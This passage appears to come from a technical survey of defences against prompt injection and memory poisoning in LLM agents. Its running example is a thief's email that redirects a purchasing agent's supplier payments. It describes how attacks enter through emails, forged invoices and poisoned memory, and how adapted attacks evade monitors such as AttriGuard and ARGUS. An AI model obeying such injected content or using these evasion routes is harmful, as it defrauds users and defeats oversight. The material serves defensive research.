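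TraceAegis first works out how the tools depend on one another. It gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal run, and adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs. Tools that can appear in either order end up on the same level. For example, one test agent, which works for a clinic, looks up symptom keywords, identifies the departments the patient needs, and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can fetch the two checklists in either order, so TraceAegis splits this run into two shorter chains, one for each department.

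A language model then writes a rule for each type of chain, stating when that chain is appropriate. For example, if past patients with knee pain and others with arm pain went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms. To check a new run, TraceAegis splits it into chains in the same way and raises an alarm if any chain never appeared in the normal runs. If all the chains did appear, a language model checks each one against the conditions in its rule.

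The tests used the clinic agent and a procurement agent, with 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of these contained unfamiliar sequences of calls, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal runs for the clinic agent and 93% for the procurement agent, while DeepSeek-V3 on its own caught 78% and 76%. The published figures imply false-positive rates of about 3% and 7% for TraceAegis.

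Splitting the runs mattered most. Without it, the F1 score on the clinic runs fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments. Without the conditions, the score fell only to 0.908. The content check also depends heavily on the language model. In the procurement test, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model tried, but it caught from 64 (with the smaller Gemma 3 27B) to 130 (with DeepSeek-V3) of the familiar sequences with wrong content.

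The thief's attack could well fall into this harder group. If the purchasing agent has ever corrected a supplier's record before paying, the sequence is familiar. The payment also matches the account on file, because the agent changes the record first.

A technology company also tried TraceAegis on attacks by its own security testers against a vulnerability-finding agent. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs with tampered sequences. In one such run, a configuration file in a public code repository made the agent write its report before running the tests the report was supposed to cover. *TraceAegis* gives no false-alarm rate for the company test and no latency for any test. Looking up a chain should be fast, but comparing conditions requires a call to a language model.

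### Comparing a run with its task

A run can follow a normal order and still be wrong for the task. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, therefore trained a detector on pairs of tasks and runs. One small network turns the user's request into a list of 128 numbers. Another processes the steps in order and compresses them into a second list of 128 numbers, from which a decoder tries to rebuild the original steps. Training minimises

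loss = max(0, d(task, own run) − d(task, other run) + 1) + 0.5 × rebuilding error

where d is the distance between two lists. The first part places each task close to its own run and at least 1 unit farther from runs that belong to other tasks. The second part teaches the network how steps usually follow one another. A new run looks anomalous if it lies far from its task or if the decoder rebuilds it badly.

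Advani trained the detector on 5,752 good runs. For testing, GPT-5 created faulty runs by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones. For instance, it added a search for new apps to download to a run about roaming charges and a phone upgrade. The detector caught 91% of the faulty runs, and the published figures imply that it flagged about 5% of the good ones. A simpler method, which averaged the steps before looking for outliers, caught only 57%, because a single bad step has little effect on an average.

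Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds to check a run on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary one, compared with 557 to 735 for the language models that Advani called over the internet. One of those models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had a slightly higher F1 score than Trajectory Guard, 0.95 against 0.92.

The evidence that Trajectory Guard can detect attacks is weaker. It caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark, but Advani's test included no good runs from that benchmark, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would also have scored well. Its F1 score also fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more, because 128 numbers cannot hold all the detail of a long run and valid long runs begin to look anomalous.

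### Signals borrowed from payment fraud

Fraud systems at banks seldom judge a payment by itself. They also consider whether the recipient is new and how quickly risky transactions follow one another. Yu and colleagues calculate similar signals after every turn of an agent's session. Their detector uses 42 features, including:

- whether the email recipient or file path is missing from a profile of harmless sessions;
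- the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool;
- whether the risk of the tools keeps rising;
- the number of turns between the first reading of sensitive data and a later message to an outsider.

Suppose the purchasing agent reads the thief's email, changes the supplier's record and requests a payment, and the company classes the last two actions as high-risk. The second feature is then 2/3. If the company also keeps a profile of bank accounts, the thief's account counts as new.

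XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, turns the features into a risk score. Two thresholds on this score determine whether the harness allows the action, restricts it (for instance by asking for confirmation) or blocks it. The detector builds its profile from harmless sessions only, but trains the trees on labelled attacks.

In a simulation with 1,200 harmless and 1,200 adversarial test sessions, the detector stopped 92% of the attacks before they did harm. Its AUROC was 0.97, and a check took 4.6 milliseconds on a single processor thread. The F1 score was only 0.76, partly because Yu and colleagues scored every partial session and counted the early turns of an attack as adversarial even if nothing suspicious had happened yet.

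The simulation favours these features. Yu and colleagues generated the sessions from templates and labelled a session adversarial if it combined a sensitive read with a leak to an outsider, or if it ran an unauthorised privileged command. Several of the features measure almost the same things as these criteria. A keyword filter also stopped 68% of the attacks, mainly by matching the names of sensitive files. The results show that a detector that needs very little computation can recognise these patterns, but they do not show how often real attacks follow them.

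### Labelling every step of an attack

An operator who learns that a run was hijacked still has to find out where the attack entered and which actions to undo. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 synthetic runs with a label on each of their 71,024 steps. The runs cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. A step is "benign" if it serves the user's task and "hijacked" if it serves the attacker. A step that brings in an injected instruction is an "injection point" if the agent later acts on it, and a "failed injection" if the agent refuses.

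Here is how these labels apply to an invented run of the purchasing agent.

| Step | Action | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List new emails | Nine supplier emails | Benign |
| 2 | Look up the packaging supplier's orders | Three unpaid orders | Benign |
| 3 | Read the packaging supplier's email | An invoice and the paragraph about a new account | Injection point |
| 4 | Replace the account number on file | Record updated | Hijacked |
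| 5 | Pay all open invoices to the new account | Payment accepted | Hijacked |
| 6 | Save a note about the new account | Note saved | Hijacked |

If the agent had read the email, refused the request and carried on with its task, step 3 would be labelled a failed injection and the other steps benign. So the label of step 3 depends on what the agent does afterwards.

In 3,136 of the 5,536 attacked runs, every step after the injection serves the attacker, as in the table. In another 1,500, the agent obeys the injection for one or two steps and then returns to its task. In the remaining 900, it continues with its task and takes a single hijacked step later. The harmless runs include 1,500 in which the agent resists an injection and 1,500 that only resemble attacks. In one of the latter, an email thread asks the reader to forward a document to an audit address that belongs to the user's own company.

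Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained their detector, DriftNet, on this collection. A pretrained sentence encoder, which they left unchanged, converts the text of each step into 768 numbers. Four more numbers record whether the agent's action involves email addresses or web links, and whether these lie outside the user's known contacts and domains. In one banking run, a fee lookup returns a fake policy with an instruction to send customer information to an outside address. The four numbers are all zero at that step because the agent's action contains no email addresses or web links. They change at the next step, when the agent adds the outside address as a payment beneficiary.

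The purchasing agent would need a similar feature for bank accounts. The harness would have to compare each account with a copy of the supplier records made before the run. Otherwise, once the agent had changed the records, the thief's account would count as a known one.

A small transformer with fewer than two million trained parameters then processes all the steps together. It outputs the probability that the run was hijacked and a label for each step. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested it on 1,722 runs whose task templates did not appear in the training data. DriftNet caught 763 of the 775 hijacked runs, with an F1 score of 0.983, and found the exact injection point in 98.7% of them. It raised no alarms on the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an attack, but it flagged 6 of the 204 look-alikes and 8 of the 525 ordinary runs.

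Pinjari and Saint-Germain score how well DriftNet marks the hijacked steps. They divide the number of steps it correctly marks as hijacked by the number that are either hijacked or marked as hijacked. If DriftNet marked steps 4 and 5 in the table but missed step 6, the score would be 2/3. The average score over the attacked test runs was 0.979.

A simpler classifier, which relied on clues such as outside recipients and suspicious words, caught 90% of the runs in which every later step was hijacked. It caught only 11% of those in which the agent recovered and 17% of those with a delayed action. DriftNet caught 98.6% and 93.2% of these two groups, respectively.

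In 11 of DriftNet's 12 misses, the hijacked actions involved no outside address or link. In one, the agent froze a bank card. Nine of the missed runs had no readable instruction at the supposed injection point, so the data may be at fault. DriftNet assigned 11 of the 12 a hijack probability below 0.12, so a slightly lower alarm threshold would not have caught them.

DriftNet works on recorded runs, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest that the same model could score a run as it happens and identify the injection point once the first hijacked action follows. For the purchasing agent, this could be early enough to stop the payment, though the supplier's record might already have changed.

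### A lookup that reaches 86%

DriftNet's scores may partly reflect how the data was made. Llama 3.3 70B wrote every run in AgentDrift, and each run has an invented user with a company and a list of contacts. Several generation jobs started at the same time and created separate sets of users, so in four of the five domains most users appear in only one type of run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tried a lookup that predicts whether a run was attacked from the user's identity alone. It was 86% accurate, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common class. On the split of the data used to test DriftNet, it reached 87%.

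DriftNet's four extra numbers don't reveal who the user is, but its sentence encoder processes names and addresses. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that the lookup cannot explain the step labels, because a user's identity doesn't determine which step carries the injection. This argument is weaker than it seems, because most users in those four domains belong to a single attack pattern, and the pattern nearly determines the injection step. The injection comes at step 3 in 91% of the runs where every later step is hijacked, and at step 2 in almost all the other attacked runs.

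The email runs are a better check because all types of run there share the same 47 sets of users and contacts, and the lookup reached only 48%. DriftNet's F1 score on email was 0.990, so it must have used other evidence. Some of that evidence could still be specific to the dataset, since 29% of the injected texts across AgentDrift mention an address at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend further tests with names removed, or with users who don't appear in the training data. They have not tested DriftNet on real traffic, on runs longer than 11 steps, or against an attacker who knows how it works.

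### General models judging whole runs

An operator without labelled attacks could ask a general-purpose model whether a run looks safe. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite ATBench, a 2026 benchmark on which even frontier models reached an F1 score of only 76.7% at this task. The gap between that score and DriftNet's 98.3% is weak evidence about which is better, because ATBench contains different runs and covers other risks, and DriftNet was trained on thousands of runs from the same generator that produced its test runs.

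General-purpose models can also react to suspicious words, as some small classifiers do. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked Llama 3.3 to review the runs it had written, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless look-alikes. A manual check of a sample supported the original labels.

Part of the problem may be that the model has no baseline for the agent's normal behaviour. TraceAegis gave DeepSeek-V3 rules drawn from past runs, and the model's F1 score on the clinic data rose from 0.850 to 0.965. A stronger model might need less help, but it would still need information about which recipients and procedures a company considers normal.

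### When the task is new

Suppose the employee asks the purchasing agent to claim a refund for damaged goods, which it has never done before. The detectors would treat this request differently.

| Detector | What it needs | What it can miss | A legitimate new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceAegis* | Normal runs of each usual task, and a language model | Attacks that follow a familiar order and meet the usual conditions | Raises an alarm if any chain of calls is new |
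| Advani's Trajectory Guard | Good runs with their tasks, and some faulty runs to set the threshold | Harmful steps that seem to suit the task | May pass if the steps suit the request |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | Labelled attacks, known recipients and a list of risky tools | Attacks that use known recipients and low-risk tools | A new recipient counts as one signal among 42 |
| Pinjari and Saint-Germain's DriftNet | Attacks labelled step by step, and the user's contacts | Delayed actions that involve no outsider | Usually passes if it resembles the training domains |

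Only DriftNet's test deliberately held back whole tasks, but they came from the same five domains as the training data. Its false-alarm rate was highest, at 3.9%, for web browsing, where legitimate tasks also lead to unfamiliar sites. An operator using TraceAegis would have to add approved refund runs to the baseline, taking care not to add a hijacked one.

An honest supplier that changes banks is a harder case, because the agent acts just as it does for the thief. It reads an email, updates the record and pays a new account. Replaying the run without the email would show in both cases that the email caused the change. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the run about who sent the email and whether anyone has confirmed the change with the supplier.

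AgentDrift hardly tests this case, because only about 10% of its look-alikes involve an outside recipient. A detector trained on it could learn to treat any unknown recipient as a sign of attack. For a payment, an alarm like that is a good reason to call the supplier, but it doesn't prove that the run was hijacked.

### Following an attack from one agent to another

When several agents share a task, one agent's log may show only a small part of the attack. If a sub-agent's summary leads another agent to pay a thief, the paying agent appears to be simply following a report. A monitor therefore needs to see the messages between agents.

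*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges. Before the system runs, the monitor maps the connections that the system's design allows. During a run, it records the connections the agents actually use. It then checks whether each agent keeps to its role, whether any message contains an injection, and whether the whole route matches a known attack path. The last check is meant to catch steps that are "individually benign but jointly harmful".

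A language model proposes the attack paths and security experts revise them. He et al. chose not to treat every unexpected route as an attack, because this would cause too many false alarms. If a route looks suspicious but its agents and messages seem normal, the monitor checks them again with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person.

One of the two case studies is an email assistant with separate agents for classifying, summarising and answering messages. An attacker sends what looks like a notice from the personnel department, with a malicious link and a request to forward it. The classifier marks the email as suitable for an automatic reply, and the answering agent forwards the link. Legitimate automatic replies pass through the same agents in the same order, so the monitor cannot detect the attack from that sequence alone. It also has to detect the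 instruction in the email and the unauthorised recipient.

In the other case, a group of agents handles a file containing a message that they can see its contents only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent passes the message to the orchestrator, which asks a third agent to run the program, and the program uploads a file of secrets. He and colleagues report that their monitor traced both attacks, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates, so the case studies show only that the approach can work.

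Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, measured how far a graph-based detector can limit the spread of an attack. They distinguish attacking agents, whose prompts, memory or tools the attacker has corrupted, from infected agents, which were sound until messages from other agents misled them. An infected agent can keep spreading false information after the operator has removed the attacking agents. When they dealt only with attacking agents, attack success after three rounds of messages was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when they dealt with both kinds.

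For each agent, INFA-Guard considers its latest message, how that message differs from the previous one, and the average of all its messages so far. A graph neural network, which combines each agent's data with that of its neighbours, then estimates the probability that the agent is attacking and the probability that it is infected. Since an infection has to come from a neighbour, training adds a penalty for predicting an isolated one:

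penalty = p × (1 − a)² × (1 − b)²

Here p is the agent's estimated probability of infection, and a and b are the highest probabilities of attack and infection among its neighbours. If p is 0.8 and both a and b are 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52. If a neighbour is probably an attacker, with a at 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.006.

INFA-Guard replaces suspected attackers with copies of a trusted agent and has a language model remove harmful content from the messages of infected agents. Zhou and colleagues tested it on groups of GPT-4o-mini agents and measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers. After three rounds, this share fell from 67.5% to 2.1% in tool attacks and from 38.3% to 6.1% in memory attacks. An earlier graph detector that looked only for attackers reduced the shares to 13.1% and 18.0%. INFA-Guard did less well against misleading prompts on a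 set of common-sense questions, where the share fell from 59.3% to 23.3%.

INFA-Guard also worked on larger groups without retraining, reducing the share from 17.3% to 9.2% in a group of 50 agents. But it needs labelled examples of attacks for training and must observe at least one round of messages before it can identify a threat. It is therefore better suited to agents that discuss a question over several rounds than to a purchasing pipeline in which the first message can trigger a payment.

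## Testing whether untrusted content caused an action

An honest supplier's change of bank can look just like a thief's, so the test is whether anyone with authority over the account number asked for it. Some defences therefore look for the reason behind an action, either by repeating the agent's latest step with part of its input altered or by tracing the action back to the text that supports it.

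### Two identical changes of bank details

Suppose the packaging supplier's email gives a new account number. In one case, the employee has phoned the supplier, confirmed the change and told the agent to use the details in the email. In the other, the employee has only told the agent to deal with the invoices. The email and the tool call that replaces the account number are identical in both cases, but the employee authorised the change only in the first. A detector that reads just the email and the call must classify both cases the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

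*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves that guessing does not help a detector distinguish an authorised case from an unauthorised one with identical text. A detector that answers "authorised" with probability p is right with probability p in the authorised case and 1 − p in the unauthorised case, which averages to 1/2. Xiao illustrates this with 64 pairs of cases that have identical text but different permissions. A detector that always gave the same answer was right in 64 of the 128 cases, while one that checked the permissions was right in all 128.

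Adding the employee's request to the detector's input would settle the bank example. It would not help if the request were also identical and only the sender differed. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit for that situation. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts an account number when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Any system that has only the text to go on obeys

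p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads when a change is genuine and when an attacker has forged it. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of texts. If TV is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine changes must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine notices perfectly, TV is 0 and the system accepts genuine and forged changes equally often. A system can recognise an order to ignore previous instructions from its text because honest sources don't send such orders, but a forged notice about a new account is harder to recognise because honest sources send those too.

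Fei and colleagues therefore derive permissions only from the user's own messages, which the harness authenticates on arrival. In one of their experiments, the user had specified an account for the rent payment, and a planted notice gave a different one. When a model wrote the payment policy from a summary of the whole conversation, the policy allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when a different model wrote it. Policies written from the user's messages alone never allowed it. But if the user tells the agent to get the account number from a document, the harness also has to authenticate the document's source.

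*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes sending permissions over a signed channel so that injected text cannot forge them. The text can still influence any choice that a permission leaves open. If the purchasing agent may pay suppliers at any account, injected text could redirect a payment to the thief's account without any further permission.

Trusting everything from a source is also too coarse. In a test case from *FORK* (2026), a user asks an agent to adjust the rent according to a landlord's notice. The agent is allowed to use the notice to raise the payment from 1,100 to 1,200, but not to change the recipient. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attacker inside the organisation, whose emails come from a source the system trusts.

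### Rerunning the step without the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, assume that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's task. If so, the agent should propose the same action even when the task is missing. MELON tests this at every step:

1. The agent reads its full context and proposes its next tool calls.
2. MELON copies all the tool results so far into a second prompt, leaving out the user's task and the agent's earlier actions. A neutral task replaces the user's: summarise the content, and follow any instructions it contains.
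3. The same model answers the second prompt. MELON does not execute the tool calls in this answer, but adds them to a list that it keeps for the whole run.
4. MELON reduces each call to the details that matter for security, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers. If the cosine similarity between a proposed call and a listed one exceeds 0.8 (1 means the lists point in the same direction), MELON stops the run.

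Here is how the test might go for the purchasing agent when the employee has not authorised the change.

| The agent has just read | Call with the employee's task | Call with the neutral task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of new emails | Open the packaging supplier's email | None | The run continues |
| The packaging supplier's email | Look up the supplier's open invoices | Replace the account number on file | No match yet, but the replacement goes on the list |
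| Three open invoices | Replace the account number on file | Pay the invoices to the new account | The replacement matches the list, and MELON stops the run |

The list is necessary because an agent often does some of the user's work before it starts on the attacker's. But the table would look much the same if the employee had confirmed the new account and told the agent to use it, and MELON would then stop the agent from doing what the employee asked.

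Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with four attack wordings. With GPT-4o as the agent, average attack success fell from 16% to 0.24%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 80% to 68%. MELON raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out unverified instructions from an outside source, and Zhu and colleagues consider the alarms justified. One of these tasks was to pay a bill whose text named the account, as the purchasing agent does every week.

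MELON needs a second model call at every step, which roughly doubles the cost, but the two calls can run at the same time. MELON cannot catch attacks that need no tool call, such as text that leads the agent to recommend an expensive purchase. Such attacks made up 73% of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined.

They also give a mathematical guarantee for a version that averages the results of n different neutral tasks. If harmless actions have an average similarity μ below the alarm threshold θ, the probability of a false alarm is at most

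exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, this is about 0.0003. The guarantee does not cover the bill, because the bill contains a payment request whatever the neutral task is. The similarity would probably stay above the threshold no matter how many reruns MELON made.

### Keeping the task and weakening the text

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep the user's task in the rerun and weaken the outside text instead. They expect a legitimate action to survive if the text still supplies facts but no longer gives orders. They define the text's control effect on a tool call as

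control effect = log p − log p₀

where p is the probability of the call with the original text, and p₀ is its probability with text that informs the agent but cannot steer it. If weakening an email lowers the probability of a payment from 0.8 to 0.02, the control effect is log 40, or about 3.7. Many closed models do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call survives a single rerun:

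1. The agent proposes its next tool calls from the original text.
2. A helper model rewrites the newest tool result. It turns code-like structures into prose and commands into reported speech, so "pay the new account" might become "the email says that payments should go to the new account".
3. The agent's model repeats the step with the same task and earlier actions, but with the rewritten results. Because the earlier actions are fixed, a different call is unlikely to come from an earlier change of plan.
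4. If the rerun proposes the same tool with the same arguments, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a helper model judges whether the call still fits the task. If the rerun does not use the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns a warning, and the agent continues.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the check, because rewriting can lose details. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent that acted on the rewritten text completed 62% of harmless tasks, compared with 71% under AttriGuard.

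He and colleagues compared the two rerun methods on AgentDojo, averaging attack success over four attack wordings.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmless tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success | Llama 3.3 70B, harmless tasks completed | Llama 3.3 70B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58% | 16.9% | 60% | 15.5% |
| MELON | 54% | 0.3% | 54% | 10.5% |
| AttriGuard | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |

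Zhu and colleagues had measured only 1.3% attack success against MELON on the same Llama model, so MELON's protection seems to depend on the attack wording or the test set-up. AttriGuard's scores of zero exclude 62 of the original 944 attack cases. In those cases, either the attacker needed no tool call or the user had left the whole decision to the document, and He and colleagues do not claim to defend against either.

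Stronger rewriting stopped more attacks in the GPT-4.1-mini test. When the helper model only turned code-like structures into prose, 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with none when it rewrote the content as reported speech.

AttriGuard is also slower than MELON. On Llama, the average task took 41 seconds with AttriGuard, 29 with MELON and 14 without a defence. With AttriGuard, the agent's model read about twice as many tokens as it did without a defence, not counting the helper model's calls.

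### Tracing an action back to its evidence

Attacks written to fit the task, such as the false service charge on an electricity bill, are what Weng and colleagues call context-aware. The agent can't ignore the bill, because it needs the amount and the account from it. Weng and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, does not rerun the agent. It keeps a graph of the run, with links from each text to the actions it may have influenced and from each action to the text it returned. The procedure has five steps:

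1. ARGUS enters the system prompt and the user's request as benign, and draws up three limits on the task from the request.
2. When the agent reads a new text, a model divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. If a bill demands an extra payment under a "compliance policy" that the agent has never looked up, that passage is anomalous.
3. Before any action that changes something, a model traces each argument back through the graph to the passages that support it.
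4. If an argument has no support or relies on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same value.
5. ARGUS compares the whole action with the limits from the first step. It releases the action if it passes, and otherwise blocks it and tells the agent what to verify.

This procedure tests whether an action is justified, which is slightly different from testing what caused it. If an injection prompts a payment that the benign evidence also supports, ARGUS allows the payment.

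Weng and colleagues built AgentLure, a benchmark of 40 tasks that depend on outside text, with eight attacks on each task. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ARGUS cut attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%. MELON lowered it further, to 1.6%, but blocked at least one action in 35% of the harmless tasks, compared with 7.5% for ARGUS. The agent completed 65% of the harmless tasks with MELON, 87.5% with ARGUS and 92.5% with no defence. On AgentDojo, ARGUS reduced attack success from 38.1% to 5.0%.

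Weng and colleagues report that ARGUS increases token use by 24%. A model must label every new text, and each action that changes something then needs two or three checks. Most of the protection comes from the labels. When Weng and colleagues treated every text as benign, attack success rose to 25.0%, close to the undefended rate. ARGUS therefore relies on a model recognising suspicious text, and a well-written forgery can defeat it.

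One attack used a forged invoice. The attacker's account number was the only one in the evidence and nothing in the graph conflicted with it, so ARGUS released the payment. Weng and colleagues recommend signed records, checks on the issuer and comparisons between records. The purchasing agent has an older account number on file, so a comparison would reveal a conflict, but it could not show which number was right.

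### When the test gives the wrong answer

If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, anyone who can edit the list can give the agent instructions. MELON tends to block such requests, including legitimate ones, while AttriGuard tends to let the instructions through. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which marks outside text as data inside the model, has the same weakness. Every attack that succeeded against it involved an explicit request to use the data as instructions. None of these methods can verify that the list is genuine.

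A request that delegates only part of a decision is easier to protect. In an example from He and colleagues, a user wants an email to go to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise. The page's language is allowed to determine which of them receives the email, but an email to Carol would require additional influence from the page's text, which the rerun can detect.

Users often do not specify how much they are delegating. In an AttriGuard rerun, the purchasing agent would still have to deal with the invoices and would read that the supplier wants payments sent to a new account. If the model treated the account change as part of that task, it would propose the same update again, and AttriGuard would allow it.

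A company can settle the question in advance by deciding which sources may set which details. *GreyZone* (2026), a collection of attacks on realistic applications, includes a rule for a banking assistant that a note on an invoice must not redirect the payment. In one run, the assistant still chose the attacker's payee and asked the user to confirm, which left the user to spot the wrong name.

*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) describes a way to enforce such rules by finding the instruction that guided a decision, looking up who provided it, and raising an alarm if that provider has less authority than the action requires. The purchasing company could let a supplier's email set the amount of an invoice but require the employee's authority for a new account. The method works only if the harness keeps accurate provenance labels, which record where each piece of content came from and how far to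 trust it.

An injected goal can also overlap with the user's task. When He and colleagues let an attacker adapt to AttriGuard, every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker presented the site as a source of further information, so the agent visited it as a plausible part of its work. The text contained no order that AttriGuard could weaken. A thief could use the same approach by stating the new bank details as a plain fact.

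A rerun can differ from the original run by chance. He and colleagues saw some variation even with the models' randomness setting at zero. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which take up to 18 tool calls, AttriGuard reduced the share that Llama 3.3 70B completed by roughly 20%. If each legitimate call had an independent 1% chance of disappearing in the rerun, an 18-call task would have a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it.

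### Actions that depend on content with no authority

An agent can choose the right action and still be sensitive to text that should not influence its choice. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this sensitivity on 450 tasks in which a model had to choose a tool and its arguments. Each task included a policy on which sources could determine the choice. Liao and colleagues added one statement to the prompt, described its source as either trusted or untrusted, and kept everything else the same.

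Changing the source label changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases when the statement contradicted the correct answer, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. The label therefore had some effect, which was mostly helpful. When the statement contradicted the correct answer, switching the label from trusted to untrusted corrected the model's choice in 4.0% of cases and made a correct choice wrong in 1.2%.

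Untrusted statements still affected the models. Averaged over five open-weight models, the error rate was 6.7% without the extra statement and 9.5% when an untrusted source supplied a contradicting one. Without the written policy, the error rate with the contradicting statement was 14.9%. The policy reduced one Mistral model's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not help DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Liao and colleagues also removed trusted evidence to see what models would rely on instead. In one task, the user authorised two bags for a flight, but an old stored preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags when it had both pieces of information, four without the authorisation, and two again when the old preference was also removed. The same pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons across four models. These rates come from prompts that deliberately mix good and bad evidence and label the sources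 in the text, so they do not measure how often the problem occurs in real use.

The baggage case shows that tests examining only the current action can miss a false note in the agent's memory. As long as the purchasing agent can look up the supplier's old account, it may pay correctly despite the note, and a rerun would show nothing wrong. If the lookup fails one week, the agent could rely on the note to choose where to send the money. The harness can prevent this by holding the payment whenever the trusted record is missing.

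## Auditing long-term memory and removing poisoned entries

Suppose a monitor stops the first payment to the thief, but only after the purchasing agent has saved its note about the new account. The note can still cause a payment a month later, when the order database is down. The malicious email and the fraudulent payment are then in different sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* concludes from this pattern that a memory audit has to span sessions, because no single session contains evidence of both the memory write and its later use.

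Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, turn this idea into an audit rule. The audit starts from a write to memory, traces the content back to its source, and follows it forward to any later use. It reports poisoning if the source was untrusted and the content influenced later reasoning or actions. In their test case, an attacker wrote a command to delete the agent's workspace and disguised it as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the command as a user preference and ran it in a later session, and the audit connected the two events through the stored entry. The audit works only if the harness logs both memory writes and recalls.

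### How poison enters memory and returns

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo from series of separate tasks that share one memory, and usually planted the attacker's text in the first task of a series. After each task, the memory system processes the session in its own way. Before the next task, it supplies the entries it ranks as relevant. In the banking tasks, the attacker aims to have $10 transferred to a particular account.

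The table gives results for 93 series of 3 to 35 tasks, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. "Stored" is the share of runs in which at least part of the attack entered memory. "Recalled" is the share of later tasks in which the memory system returned some of it, and "acted on" is the share in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. For the last column, another model refined the attack's wording for each memory system.

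| Memory system | What it returns | Stored | Recalled | Acted on | Acted on, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Session notes and notes linked to them | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | Facts from a graph | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | A core block that is always present, plus search results | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from sessions | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
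| Memora | Facts and the past sessions linked to them | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Poisoned entries in long-term memory do not always reach the agent. Graphiti stores the text of each session but returns only facts extracted from it, and in one banking run those facts left out the attack. Even when the memory system returned the original attack, the agent acted on it in only about a quarter of cases, or 14% with Mem0.

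A harmless entry can also bring back poisoned content. In one Memora run, the search found 12 facts but not the session that contained the attack. Memora then added the past sessions linked to those facts, including the poisoned one. In the same way, a harmless fact about the packaging supplier's delivery times could bring back the session in which the agent read the thief's email. A log of search results would omit that session, so the harness has to record everything the memory system supplies.

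Poison can also spread, because when an agent recalls the attack and acts on it, the memory system may save the result as a new entry or rewrite an old one. With A-MEM, 40% of the recalls that contained poison included at least one of these new or rewritten entries, and the share rose to 63% with the refined attack. Deleting only the original poisoned entry would leave the others in place.

A long history of harmless use weakened the attacks. In a test with mixed tasks, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations. The agent then acted on the poisoned entries in at most 5% of later tasks with any memory system, and in none with Letta. But a thief may need only one payment, and with Memora the attack still succeeded in at least one later task in 45% of runs.

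### Checking an entry before saving it

When the purchasing agent saves its note, the harness can still trace the account number to an email, but the note itself may not show this. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a model's summary of poisoned content is a genuine summary whose text looks just like a summary of honest content. MemLineage therefore gives each entry a signed trust label and links entries written by the agent to the material they came from.

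The harness has to assign each entry's source label itself. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested forged entries that named the agent as their source, and a simple check of the source label let them through. The researchers' filter, SENTINEL, caught such entries by looking for signs of forged reasoning. It adds less than a millisecond to each write and raised no false alarms on 326 harmless traces. But its main check looks for false records of the agent's own reasoning, so it might miss a plain false statement about a bank account.

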